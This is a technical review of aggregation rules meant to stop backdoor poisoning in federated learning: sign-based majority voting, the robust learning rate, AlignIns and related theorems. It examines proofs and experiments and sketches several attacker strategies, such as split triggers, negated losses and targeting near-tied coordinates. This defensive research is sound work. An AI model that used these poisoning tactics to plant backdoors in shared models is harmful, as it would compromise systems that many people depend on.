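If a tenth of the clients are malicious, honest clients need a ratio above about 0.14. The ResNet-18 measurements show only that all ratios ended up below 1.15, so many coordinates may have stayed above 0.14. But the true gradient shrinks as a model approaches a critical point. If the noise stays the same, the ratio goes to zero, and so does the tolerable share of attackers. Mengoli and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest better gradient estimates, for example through momentum, which averages gradients over several steps. Their theorem also requires batches to grow, as the theorem for blind attackers does, and larger batches improve the estimates too.

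In their experiments, training tolerated more malicious clients when batches were larger. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with 27 clients, and the attackers estimated the true gradient from their own data. With batches of 64, training failed once more than a third of the clients were malicious, but with batches of 512 it succeeded even when 13 were. They ran each setting once.

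The limit on $\alpha$ is sounder than the convergence rate. The theorem and the end of its proof give different rates, and the proof's last inequality contains a factor of 1/4 that should be 1 according to the paper's own lemma. These slips change how fast the bound shrinks, but not how many attackers the vote can withstand.

A competing proof, published by Jin, Liu and colleagues in 2024, models attackers by the probability that they send the wrong sign. Mengoli and colleagues consider this too weak a model of an adversary that can do anything, and they object that the proof relies on a constant without giving a formula for it. When the attackers always send the wrong sign, however, both proofs give the same limit on the number of attackers. For 30 honest clients with $p = 0.6$, there must be fewer than six.

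### Honest clients with different data

Both theorems assume that every honest client's gradient equals the gradient of the overall loss plus zero-mean noise. This holds for i.i.d. data but generally not for non-i.i.d. data. For example, if three honest clients have noise-free gradients of −1, −1 and +5 on some coordinate, the average is +1 but the majority vote is negative. Larger batches do not help, because they only reduce noise and these gradients have none.

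In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020) give a condition for this setting in terms of $q$, the honest clients' average probability of sending the wrong sign. If $q$ is below one half, the vote is wrong with probability at most $[4q(1-q)]^{N/2}$, a bound that falls quickly as clients are added. In the three-client example, however, $q$ is two thirds, so the result does not guarantee convergence.

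One solution is to make the signs random. A client with gradient entry $g$ sends +1 with probability $(b+g)/2b$ and −1 otherwise, where $b$ is at least as large as the absolute value of any client's entry. A client's average vote is then $g/b$, so larger gradients have more influence even though each client still sends one bit. With $b = 5$, the two clients with −1 each vote minus 60% of the time, and the client with +5 always votes plus. The majority is now correct 64% of the time.

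The repair makes the vote easier to attack. The vote can withstand only fewer attackers than the absolute value of the sum of the honest gradients, divided by $b$. In this example that limit is 3/5, so even one attacker is too many. If all honest clients had the same gradient, the limit could be almost as high as the number of honest clients. A server whose clients hold very different data therefore has little protection, even with a voting rule that converges.

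### The theorem for the robust learning rate

Ozdayi and colleagues prove a convergence bound for RLR on FedAvg. It covers $n$ equally weighted clients that each take one gradient step per round. After $T$ rounds, the average squared gradient satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2(f_0 - f^*)}{\eta T} + L^2M^2 + \frac{L\eta\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $L$ is a single number that limits how fast the gradient can change, $\sigma^2$ limits the noise and $M$ is a clipping limit.

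The most important condition is that every coordinate must miss the learning threshold with a probability below 0.25, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The proof treats reversals as independent of the size and direction of the average update. Under that assumption, if the server reversed a step with probability $q$, the average step would be $1 - 2q$ times the normal one. It would be half the normal size at $q = 0.25$, zero at $q = 0.5$ and in the opposite direction above that.

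Near-tied coordinates do not meet this condition. If ten clients vote at random and $\theta = 4$, the margin is too small whenever four, five or six of them vote plus, which happens in 672 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns, or 65.6%. With 33 clients and $\theta = 7$, random votes miss the threshold about 70% of the time. To miss it less than 25% of the time, each client would have to send the prevailing sign with a probability of about 0.74 with ten clients and 0.65 with 33. Ozdayi and colleagues consider their condition reasonable if attackers are a minority and honest clients agree often enough. Given how honest signs behave late in training, there is little reason to expect every coordinate to satisfy it.

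The condition is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of RLR, because it applies to every coordinate, including those an attacker is trying to change. The theorem describes training in which the server rarely needs the defence, and it would no longer apply if RLR worked as intended and reversed the attacker's step on some coordinate in most rounds.

Even when the condition holds, the bound does not go to zero. More rounds shrink the first term and a smaller learning rate shrinks the last, but $L^2M^2$ remains. The theorem defines $M$ as a limit on the size of the clients' parameters. If a critical point also lies within that limit, it is at most $2M$ from the current model, so the squared gradient is at most $4L^2M^2$ before any training. The theorem improves on this by at most a factor of four. If $M$ limited only the updates, as clipping does elsewhere in the paper, the constant would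 be much smaller, but more rounds would still not shrink it.

The proof also has gaps. It covers only the case in which the server reverses all coordinates or none. The mixed case, which is how RLR normally operates, is left out as similar but more tedious. The proof also treats the reversals as independent of the average update, although the server derives both from the same clients' values. The theorem allows a step size of up to $(1-p_0)/L$, where $p_0$ is the limit on the chance of missing the threshold, but the last step of the proof requires a limit of $(1-4p_0)/L$, which is a quarter as large when $p_0 = 0.2$.

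The theorem does not include an attacker. The loss $f$ is an average over all participating clients, so if some of them train on poisoned data, $f$ includes their poisoned examples. A model could then lower $f$ by learning the backdoor.

### Why a convergent model can carry a backdoor

A model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows that training can converge and still leave a backdoor. Let the loss on the main task be $(x-1)^2$, and suppose that the model behaves as the attacker wants on inputs with the trigger once $y$ reaches 3. The points (1, 0) and (1, 3) are both critical points with a loss of zero, so training has converged at either one, but only the model at (1, 3) has the backdoor.

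The attacker can also reach the second point with little opposition from honest clients. They have no preference about $y$, so their gradients on it are pure noise, with signs equally likely to be positive or negative. This is the near-tied coordinate from the earlier 33-client example, where three malicious clients won 71% of majority votes.

The convergence proofs permit this because they weight each wrong vote by its effect on the training loss. In the proof of Bernstein and colleagues, a fixed step of size $\delta$ in the wrong direction on coordinate $i$ worsens the loss bound by $2\delta|g_i|$. If $g_i$ is zero, the vote can be wrong in every round without worsening the bound. Their bound on the probability of a wrong vote is also uninformative on such coordinates, since with three attackers among 33 clients it exceeds 100% when the signal-to-noise ratio is below about 0.21. The proof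 still establishes convergence because the gradients on those coordinates are small compared with the noise.

Proving convergence against stronger attackers still does not rule out a backdoor. Mengoli and colleagues let attackers send any signs they like, which covers backdoor attackers. But their theorem guarantees only that the model still converges on the main task, which suits a backdoor attacker. Voting against every true sign is the strongest attack only if the aim is to raise the training loss. A backdoor attacker would rather leave most of the model alone and target its votes at the parameters that matter for the trigger.

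Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They cite earlier work showing that powerful attackers can steer training towards bad solutions, and they guarantee convergence to critical points but not the quality of those points.

The analysis of individual votes is still useful to a defender. If a tenth of the clients are malicious, a majority vote favours the honest side on every coordinate where honest clients send the correct sign more than about 56% of the time. An attacker who relies on votes therefore has to target mainly coordinates where honest signs are closer to random. The theorems do not establish how many such coordinates a real model has, or whether changing them is enough to plant a backdoor.

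### Theorems that include the backdoor

A guarantee against backdoors has to cover the model's behaviour on inputs with the trigger. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2022) proves one for a rule related to RLR. As in RLR, the server measures how far the clients' signs agree on each coordinate, but it sets the update to zero where agreement is low, while RLR reverses it. On the remaining coordinates it uses a trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values before averaging. The trimmed mean prevents a single huge value from overruling the clients' agreement, which can happen when RLR is used with FedAvg.

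The theorem assumes that each honest client's own training would lead to some best model, that these models lie close together, and that the attacker's target lies outside the region they span. It then gives a probability that training ends near that region. If it does, the loss on triggered inputs stays above a certain level:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(w) \ge L_{\text{backdoor}}(w^*) - \gamma\,(D + s\sqrt{d})$$

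Here $w^*$ is an honest model without the backdoor, $D$ is the diameter of the region, $s$ is the largest step on any coordinate, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the backdoor loss can change. A high loss on triggered inputs means the model does not reliably give the attacker's label.

The guarantee is weak for a realistic network. The theorem raises the chance for one coordinate to the power $d$, so for a model with 1.2 million parameters, a chance of 99.9999% per coordinate leaves about 30% overall. The chance per coordinate is also hard to keep high. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, and the strictest matching threshold, the guaranteed chance of a step towards the honest region in one round is the chance that all 16 honest clients send the correct sign. If each does so 90% of the time, that chance is 18.5%. Non-i.i.d. data increase $D$ and weaken the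 bound further.

As with majority voting, Wang and colleagues' guarantee gets worse where the loss is flat, because honest gradients are small there and noise flips their signs more often. They argue that more accurate gradient estimates would help. Their theorem does not carry over to majority voting or RLR, which both move the model even when the vote is close.

*CRFL* (2021) provides a different kind of guarantee, a certificate that the model's prediction on a given test input stays the same as long as the attacker's changes to its training data are smaller than some radius. The radius grows when the server adds more noise to the model, and shrinks when there are more attackers, when they poison a larger share of their data or when they boost their updates more. The certificate depends on clipping and noise rather than on votes, so it does not cover signSGD or RLR.

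## The experiments of the designers

Experiments are needed to find out whether a few malicious votes can plant a backdoor in a real network. The designers of both rules ran experiments, but with different attackers in mind. Bernstein and colleagues wanted majority voting to withstand faulty machines, while Ozdayi and colleagues built RLR to stop backdoors.

### Faulty machines in a data centre

The main robustness test of majority voting was the seven-machine experiment mentioned earlier, in which training still worked when three machines inverted their signs. The machines trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each machine kept a running average of its gradients and sent the signs of that average. Bernstein and colleagues tuned the training settings without attackers and later had to lower the learning rate only for the run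 with three attackers.

A short calculation shows why the model could still learn. If each machine computes the correct sign of a coordinate with probability 0.6, the majority of seven honest machines is correct 71% of the time. If three of the seven invert their signs, the majority is correct 53% of the time, so training slows down but still makes progress. The experiment did not include attackers who knew the true sign and always voted against it. They would do far more damage, because the majority would be correct only when all four honest machines were right, which happens 13% of the time.

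A second test compared majority voting with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that discards outlying gradients and averages the rest. Seven machines trained the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some attackers multiplied their gradients by −10, and others multiplied them by 10 and gave each coordinate a random sign. Multi-Krum requires the server to set a limit on the number of attackers in advance, which can be at most two with seven machines. With more than two attackers, Multi-Krum failed completely, while majority voting got worse more gradually.

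This comparison gives little evidence about which rule is better against one or two attackers, because it used three, which is more than Multi-Krum is guaranteed to handle. The factor of ten also has no effect on a vote, which counts only signs.

Neither test included a backdoor. The attackers only tried to disrupt training, and Bernstein and colleagues measured how well the model learned its ordinary task.

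### Clients that only poison their data

In their 2021 AAAI paper on RLR, Ozdayi and colleagues tested both rules against backdoors. They used the same small five-layer network as Sun and colleagues.

For the i.i.d. test, the designers divided Fashion-MNIST evenly and at random among ten clients, one of them malicious, and trained for 200 rounds. For the non-i.i.d. test, they used the handwritten digits of Federated EMNIST and trained for 500 rounds, with about 33 of the 3,383 clients taking part in each round. In that test, the attacker wanted the model to classify a 1 with a plus sign as a 7.

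One version of the appendix lists a sampling rate of 0.1 for the i.i.d. test, which would mean one client per round. This must be a mistake, because a single vote can never reach the threshold of 4. RLR would have reversed every step, and the model could not have learned.

A tenth of the clients were malicious. They only poisoned their own data and could not see other clients' updates. Ozdayi and colleagues had them poison half of their pictures of the chosen class because the model learned the backdoor fastest at that share. In the i.i.d. test, this was about 5% of each malicious client's pictures, since the chosen class is one of ten.

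Besides FedAvg and sign aggregation, the designers tested the coordinate-wise median and FoolsGold. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates point in similar directions, because it assumes that malicious clients resemble one another when they share a goal. The designers also combined each rule with clipping and noise. In those runs, malicious clients knew the clipping limit and kept their updates within it during training.

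| Rule | Backdoor success, i.i.d. | Main-task accuracy, i.i.d. | Backdoor success, non-i.i.d. | Main-task accuracy, non-i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 1% | 93.5% | 21.1% | 98.6% |
| FedAvg | 100% | 93.4% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| FedAvg, clipping and noise | 100% | 93.2% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 93.1% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 100% | 92.8% | 82.3% | 96.3% |
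| Sign aggregation | 100% | 92.9% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| RLR on FedAvg | 0% | 92.9% | 3.4% | 94.8% |
| RLR on FedAvg, clipping and noise | 0.5% | 92.2% | 0.4% | 93.2% |

Majority voting on its own kept the backdoor out no better than averaging did. In the i.i.d. test, one malicious client in ten was enough to give the backdoor a 100% success rate under both rules. RLR on FedAvg reduced that rate to 0% and lowered main-task accuracy by half a percentage point.

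RLR reduced main-task accuracy more with non-i.i.d. data, from 98.5% to 94.8%, so the model made more than three times as many errors on ordinary digits. This fits the earlier concern that clients with different data often disagree on coordinates that no attacker has touched, which causes RLR to reverse useful steps there.

The backdoor success rate of 21.1% without an attack is also unusual. A mark in the top-left corner may simply make a 1 look more like a 7. Only about 78 percentage points of FedAvg's 99.3% are due to the attack. The rate under RLR, 3.4%, is lower than without any attack, which could mean that the reversed steps trained the model to ignore the plus sign. But the appendix gives a rate of 0% for what should be the same test without an attack, so the 21.1% may not be reliable. The tables give a single figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

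Clipping failed here, although it had worked for Sun and colleagues. Honest updates in the non-i.i.d. test had norms of about 1.5 to 2. Ozdayi and colleagues tried limits as low as 0.25, but the backdoor success rate still exceeded 99%. Sun and colleagues' attacker had to boost its update, so limiting the norm hindered the attack. A client that only poisons its data does not need an unusually large update, and a low limit also shrinks the honest updates.

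A low clipping limit also reduced RLR's main-task accuracy. In the non-i.i.d. test, RLR on FedAvg reached about 95% without clipping but only 89% to 90% with a limit of 0.25. A limit of 1 caused no visible loss. The loss at low limits matters because RLR on FedAvg needs some limit on size to stop one huge value from outweighing those of the other clients.

The i.i.d. test was not a fair test of FoolsGold, which looks for similarity between malicious clients, because there was only one malicious client. Ozdayi and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity of honest clients' data, which may also have contributed. FoolsGold also failed in the non-i.i.d. test, which is more informative because it had about three malicious clients per round.

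To see what the models had learned, Ozdayi and colleagues estimated how much each pixel contributed to the prediction for one picture from each dataset. After an attack on FedAvg, the plus sign strongly influenced the prediction. With RLR, the influence shifted back towards the sandal or the digit. The researchers had picked pictures that the RLR model classified correctly and the FedAvg model did not, so the result illustrates the difference between the models but does not explain why RLR works. A separate experiment on the influence of honest and malicious clients relates more directly to the signs of their updates.

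### More attackers and a higher threshold

Ozdayi and colleagues also tested RLR with a larger share of malicious clients, increasing the number of clients from ten to 40 and raising the threshold along with the malicious share. RLR still kept the backdoor out of the model trained on i.i.d. data, but main-task accuracy fell.

| Malicious share, i.i.d. | Threshold $\theta$ | Backdoor success, FedAvg | Backdoor success, RLR | Main-task accuracy, FedAvg | Main-task accuracy, RLR |
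|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 99.6% | 0% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 16 | 99.9% | 0% | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| 40% | 20 | 99.8% | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |

When 40% of clients were malicious, the model trained with RLR made more than twice as many errors on ordinary pictures as under FedAvg. A threshold of 20 requires at least 30 of 40 clients to agree on the direction of a step if none abstains. RLR therefore reverses many steps that match the updates of most honest clients.

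The loss would probably have been much greater if the attackers had tried to cause it. They trained on mostly correct pictures, so they had reason to vote with the honest clients on most coordinates that matter for the main task. If all 16 had voted against the 24 honest clients, even a unanimous honest vote would have produced a margin of only 8, well below the threshold of 20, and RLR would have reversed the step. That threshold is within the range that Ozdayi and colleagues recommend, here 17 to 24, but a server using it can learn only if some of the attackers vote with the honest clients.

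In the non-i.i.d. setting, RLR worked better at high malicious shares when the server switched it on late, so Ozdayi and colleagues used it only for the last 50 rounds. With a malicious share of 20%, this reduced the backdoor success rate from 99.5% to 4.3% and main-task accuracy from 97.9% to 90.7%. For a share of 40%, they set the threshold to 27. If the server still sampled about 33 clients per round, this exceeds their recommended maximum of about 20. They concede that their thresholds for the higher shares may have been more cautious than necessary.

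### Removing a backdoor late in training

Switching RLR on late also addresses another drawback, slower training. In the i.i.d. test, FedAvg passed 93% main-task accuracy in round 41, while RLR ended at 92.9% after 200 rounds. Ozdayi and colleagues therefore tried training with FedAvg until the model was nearly finished and then using RLR to remove any backdoor.

With i.i.d. data, the backdoor success rate was 100% when the server switched to the robust learning rate in round 41. By round 124 it had fallen to 0%, and main-task accuracy was 93.1%.

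With non-i.i.d. data, a small change in the threshold made a large difference to the final backdoor success rate. The server switched to RLR once main-task accuracy exceeded 97%. With $\theta = 7$, the value that had worked when RLR was on from the start, the backdoor success rate fell from 99% to 2% but then rose to 45% by round 500. With $\theta = 8$, it ended at 1.4%, and main-task accuracy was 93.4%.

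If 33 clients vote and none abstains, raising the threshold from 7 to 8 raises the majority needed for a normal step from 20 to 13 to 21 to 12. It is surprising that one vote makes so much difference. The number of malicious clients varies from round to round, so chance may explain part of the gap between 45% and 1.4%. If the gap is real, a server operator has to choose the threshold very precisely.

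The operator would also have to choose the threshold without knowing whether it stops the backdoor. Ozdayi and colleagues chose $\theta = 4$ and $\theta = 7$ because these values gave a good trade-off between stopping the backdoor and preserving main-task accuracy. They could measure whether the backdoor was stopped because they knew the trigger. An operator who does not know the trigger can measure only main-task accuracy, which favours a lower threshold, and would have no warning that the backdoor had returned. The recommended range does not help either, since it includes both 7 and 8.

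### RLR on top of majority voting

A server can combine majority voting with RLR to get both the bandwidth savings of the first and the protection of the second. The appendix reports results for this combination with the plus sign and three other triggers: a square, a copyright symbol and an Apple logo, each in the bottom-right corner. For each trigger, Ozdayi and colleagues list only the setting with the lowest backdoor success rate.

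| Trigger | Sign aggregation with RLR, i.i.d. | Sign aggregation with RLR, non-i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|
| Plus sign | 92.1% | 54.2% |
| Copyright symbol | 47.7% | 0% |
| Apple logo | 8.5% | 0% |
| Square | 4.9% | 0% |

Ozdayi and colleagues conclude that sign aggregation seems to perform well with RLR, and it did against the square and Apple logo triggers. In the i.i.d. test, however, the plus sign backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time even in the best setting, whereas RLR on FedAvg had reduced the same attack's success rate to 0%.

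Near-tied coordinates may explain the difference. Suppose that nine honest clients vote at random and one malicious client always votes plus. Under plain majority voting, the model moves in the attacker's direction on 50% of such coordinates, moves in the opposite direction on 25%, and does not move on the rest, where the vote is tied. Adding RLR with $\theta = 4$ changes the first figure to 42% and the second to 34%, so the attacker still has an advantage. With RLR on FedAvg, the model moves in the attacker's direction on only 34% and in the opposite direction on 66%, provided that the malicious value is large enough to determine the sign of the average.

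These figures match the order of the results for the plus sign, but they do not explain why the square was so much less successful, because the calculation does not depend on the trigger. Some triggers may rely more on coordinates where honest votes are nearly tied, or may be harder for the network to learn from a few poisoned pictures.

RLR did not always help the coordinate-wise median. In the i.i.d. test, the lowest backdoor success rates for all four triggers, between 1.9% and 10.5%, came from runs without RLR. Those runs used the strongest noise, which reduced main-task accuracy to between 85.5% and 88.7%. Ozdayi and colleagues selected these settings by their backdoor success rate, which a server could not do in practice.

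### A doubtful result for the copyright symbol

One entry in the appendix contradicts the rest. It lists a backdoor success rate of 98.7% for RLR on FedAvg with the copyright symbol as the trigger, i.i.d. data, and neither clipping nor noise. The rate for each of the other three triggers under the same conditions is 0%.

Three neighbouring entries for the copyright symbol, also without clipping, list small amounts of noise and a success rate of 0%. These runs probably had no noise, because the formula makes the standard deviation of the noise proportional to the clipping limit, which is listed as zero when there is no clipping. The accuracy figures support this reading. Without RLR, the highest noise setting reduces main-task accuracy to about 85% when the clipping limit is 6 but has almost no effect when there is no clipping. The three entries are therefore close to repeats of the doubtful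 one.

The entry may be a misprint, as the appendix has other errors. Its non-i.i.d. results for the square repeat the i.i.d. figures, and one row for sign aggregation appears to have two accuracy values in the wrong order. The AAAI version does not include the appendix, so there is no second source to check the entry against. The failure could also be real, in which case RLR failed in one of four nearly identical runs and the zeros elsewhere are less reassuring. The non-i.i.d. results for the plus sign contain another isolated failure, a success rate of 28.4% with a clipping limit of 1 and the strongest noise.

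### Attackers who respond to the defence

Ozdayi and colleagues tested RLR against two attackers who went beyond the usual data poisoning. The first split the trigger, a plus sign, among four malicious clients. Each client added only one part of it to its pictures so that its updates would look more like honest ones. The attacker intended the complete plus sign to make the finished model label a dog as a horse. The test used CIFAR-10, divided at random among 40 clients.

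| Attack and rule | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger, FedAvg | 88.6% | 79.4% | 87.5% |
| Whole trigger, RLR on FedAvg | 9.0% | 77.5% | 87.8% |
| Split trigger, FedAvg | 61.7% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Split trigger, RLR on FedAvg | 8.5% | 71.8% | 83.3% |

Without an attack, the backdoor success rates were 6.6% and 6.3%, so RLR removed nearly all of the attack's effect in both cases. It also reduced main-task accuracy by almost five points in the test with the split trigger.

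Splitting the trigger was not a hard test for RLR in particular. The attack was less successful than the ordinary one even against FedAvg, and it made the model worse at recognising ordinary dogs. It may even be counterproductive against a rule that counts votes, because four clients that train on different marks are less likely to vote alike than four that train on the same one.

The second attacker tried to exploit the reversal by sending the opposite of the update it wanted, so that the server would reverse it into the intended one. The malicious clients negated their loss function, so their training raised the loss on their poisoned data. Their updates became so large that Ozdayi and colleagues had to clip them to keep the model from diverging. The backdoor success rate was 0.7% with i.i.d. data and 3% with non-i.i.d. data.

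The attack failed because RLR reverses the combined update only where the margin is small. Everywhere else the server keeps the normal step, so an attacker who sends the opposite of the update it wants pushes the model in the wrong direction for its purpose. Negating the whole loss also makes the malicious clients vote against the main task. In the i.i.d. test, main-task accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 93.3% for the ordinary attack under the same clipping limit.

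The test does not cover two strategies that a more careful attacker could use instead of negating everything. The attacker could estimate from its own clean data which way honest clients are likely to vote, send ordinary signs where they agree, and try to change the result only where the honest vote is nearly tied. It could also vote with the minority where the margin is just above the threshold, so that the server moves against the honest majority.

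The experiments also do not cover an attacker whose updates match the signs of honest ones and differ only in size. Ozdayi and colleagues argue that an attacker could bring its loss function closer to that of honest clients, but that this would likely make the attack less effective. They did not test this claim, and it depends on their conjecture that malicious and honest updates differ in direction, which need not hold. Bhagoji and colleagues had already disguised malicious updates well enough to pass other checks.

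The backdoor tests also didn't include malicious clients that boosted their updates or sent a huge value on a coordinate where the other clients agreed. Ozdayi and colleagues recommend clipping against attackers who send arbitrarily large values, but they mean attackers who want the model to diverge.

The designers of RLR also rely on clipping against semantic backdoors, which work without a mark added to the image. They reason that such a backdoor succeeds only if the attacker boosts the malicious updates, and that clipping, used alongside RLR, would weaken the boosted updates. They report no results for RLR against a semantic backdoor. If few honest clients have pictures of the kind the attacker targets, honest clients' votes on the relevant parameters may be close to random or missing, and clipping cannot fix that.

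## Do malicious updates differ in sign or size?

A backdoor success rate shows whether a defence worked, but not whether malicious clients voted differently from honest ones. Ozdayi and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of such a difference in the model, while researchers developing several later defences looked for the difference in the clients' updates.

### Which parameters the backdoor depends on

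In the sandal experiment, a picture with a plus sign has two competing labels, sandal for the honest clients and sneaker for the attacker. After each round, Ozdayi and colleagues listed the 100 parameters that mattered most to each of these labels. They measured importance by the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix, which for parameter $w_i$ is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_j; w)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

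Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are pictures with the trigger and $y$ is one of the two labels. A parameter gets a high value if changing it slightly has a large effect on the model's probability for that label.

The researchers then tracked whether the server moved each listed parameter to lower or raise the loss. They used the sizes of these steps to compute one influence score for the attacker and one for the honest clients, leaving out parameters that counted the same way for both. Net influence is the honest score minus the attacker's, summed over the rounds.

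Under FedAvg, net influence quickly became negative, and the loss on the backdoor task fell. With RLR, net influence was positive, and the backdoor loss rose. Both results held for i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. data, so the four runs are consistent with the designers' account of why RLR works.

This evidence is indirect. The scores depend on the server's combined step, not on what each client sent, so a step on a parameter from the attacker's list counts as the attacker's influence even if honest clients caused it. The Fisher values don't show direction either, because the formula squares each derivative. A direct test of the conjecture would compare the signs that malicious and honest clients sent for these parameters, but Ozdayi and colleagues report no such comparison.

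They describe net influence as only "loosely correlated" with the backdoor loss. One possible reason is that 100 parameters make up less than 0.01% of a model with 1.2 million, and a backdoor may depend on many more. Another is that the lists change from round to round, while the running total still includes old steps on parameters that may no longer matter. Two steps of the same size can also affect the backdoor very differently.

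### How long malicious updates are

Published figures on update size mostly describe honest clients. In the RLR experiments by Ozdayi and colleagues, honest updates had a norm of around 6 in the i.i.d. setting, three to four times as large as in the non-i.i.d. setting. The paper gives no norms for the malicious updates. The difference between the honest norms shows that a clipping limit suitable for one dataset can be far too loose or too strict for another.

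Whether malicious updates have larger norms depends on the attack. In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) use inflated norms to detect attackers who scale up their updates, but warn that other attackers can bring their updates to a normal size and keep the backdoor. They also plotted how each client's training changed the model's internal representation of its inputs, and the malicious changes overlapped with the honest ones, so grouping clients by similarity would not reliably separate malicious clients from honest ones.

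Attacks on convergence show a similar pattern. In *FedSECA*, Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) compared malicious gradients with the average honest gradient while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Two of the attacks produced gradients with norms similar to honest ones but different directions. One of these, "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE), shifts each coordinate of the average honest gradient by about one standard deviation of the honest values. Agreement between signs distinguished malicious gradients from honest ones better than measures of overall similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which did not work consistently across attacks. These comparisons used only a subset of the model's parameters, and none of the attackers was trying to plant a backdoor.

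A backdoor attacker has another reason to send updates of normal size. Xu and colleagues point out that the attacker also wants the model to do well on its main task, and the entries that serve this task tend to be large. These entries can dominate the norm of a malicious update, as they do in an honest one. Xu and colleagues therefore built their defence, AlignIns, mainly around the direction of updates.

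### Comparing an update with the majority

AlignIns first takes an ordinary majority vote on the sign of each coordinate. The server uses the winning sign, which Xu and colleagues call the principal sign, to score each client rather than to update the model.

The score covers only the client's $k$ largest entries by absolute value, by default 30% of the model. It is the share of these entries whose sign matches the principal sign:

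$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{\lVert(\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i) - p)\odot \operatorname{Top}_k(\Delta_i)\rVert_0}{k}$$

The vector $p$ holds the principal signs, $\operatorname{Top}_k$ marks the $k$ largest entries with 1 and the rest with 0, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts nonzero entries. If a client's three largest entries are +0.9, −0.7 and +0.5 and the majority voted plus on all three coordinates, the client scores 2/3 for $k = 3$.

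Xu and colleagues criticise earlier sign-based defences, including RLR, because small entries often have nearly random signs, and a score that included all of them would mostly measure noise. The criticism fits RLR less well because RLR does not average over coordinates, so noise on one coordinate cannot hide disagreement on another.

The server next subtracts the median score from each client's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. It discards clients more than one standard deviation from the median in either direction, so it can also discard a client whose update agrees too closely with the majority.

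A second check computes the cosine similarity between each update and the current model's parameter vector, and discards outliers in the same way. The server then clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them.

Unlike many defences that use signs, AlignIns has been tested against several backdoor attacks, including ordinary data poisoning and triggers split between clients. In the main experiments, 20 clients, four of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues also ran the defence with some parts switched off to see what each check contributed. In this test, the attackers only poisoned their data, and the non-i.i.d. split used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

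| What the server does | Backdoor success, i.i.d. | Backdoor success, non-i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all updates | 67.6% | 86.3% |
| Checks signs only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Checks cosine only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Checks signs and cosine | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Checks both and clips | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Removes exactly the malicious clients | 2.1% | 1.8% |

With i.i.d. data, the sign check alone worked almost as well as removing exactly the four malicious clients, so the malicious updates must have differed enough in sign from the honest ones for the server to filter most of them out.

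### When honest clients also look unusual

With non-i.i.d. data, the sign check was worse than no defence, probably because the server discarded honest clients with unusual data and kept the attackers. If four of 20 clients are malicious and the server removes five honest ones, the malicious share rises from 20% to 27%. Main-task accuracy fits this explanation, since it was 80.7% with the sign check alone and 83.9% with the cosine check alone.

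Xu and colleagues tested an attack in which malicious clients keep their models within a fixed distance of the shared one. The backdoor success rate was 2.3% when both of the filter's limits were set at one standard deviation. Tightening only the limit for the cosine check to half a standard deviation raised the success rate to 63.6%. A stricter filter can therefore weaken the defence if it removes honest clients who would have outweighed the attackers.

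Xu and colleagues do not publish separate scores for malicious and honest clients, but their tests with different limits allow a rough estimate of the gap between the two groups. When they loosened both limits from one standard deviation to two, the success rate of the ordinary poisoning attack on non-i.i.d. data rose from 1.7% to 57.5%. Suppose that a fifth of the clients are malicious and that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The average malicious client then crosses a limit of one standard deviation when the groups' averages are about 1.4 times that spread apart, and a limit of two when they are about 4.3 times that spread apart. The real gap was probably between these values on at least one of the checks, and nearer the lower one, because the defence needed clipping to succeed even with the strict limits.

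Clipping reduced the success rate from 47.0% to 1.7%, a larger reduction than either check achieved on non-i.i.d. data. This is surprising because Xu and colleagues expected malicious and honest updates to be similar in size, and these attackers did not boost theirs. Malicious updates that passed the checks may still have been longer than the median. Clipping alone had failed in the RLR experiments, so it seems to help most when the server has already removed many of the attackers.

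The benefit of checking the signs of only the large entries is less clear. With both checks but no clipping, the success rate was 47.0% when the sign check covered 30% of the entries, 77.9% when it covered 50% and 61.8% when it covered 70%. If small entries only added noise, 70% should have been the worst choice. Xu and colleagues report one result per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

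The complete defence also worked when Xu and colleagues made the clients' data much less alike, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, and when the server sampled 20 of 100 clients per round. Honest and malicious clients can therefore still be distinguished on non-i.i.d. data, but not by the signs of their updates alone.

### A whole update and a single coordinate

AlignIns uses signs to identify which clients to trust, while majority voting and RLR use them to set the direction of each parameter's update. A difference in signs between malicious and benign clients can therefore help with one task but not the other.

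Suppose honest clients match the majority sign on 60% of their large entries and malicious clients on 59%. On any single coordinate, a malicious client's vote would look almost the same as an honest one. But in a model with 1.2 million parameters, AlignIns would compare 360,000 entries per client. If the signs were independent, the standard deviation of a client's score would be only about 0.08 percentage points. The one-point gap would be about twelve times as large, so the server could identify every attacker.

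Real clients' scores also vary because their data are non-i.i.d., not just by chance. If this makes honest scores vary by three points, a one-point gap is hard to distinguish from that variation, and looking at more coordinates doesn't help. A check on whole updates can therefore fail even when each client sends millions of signs.

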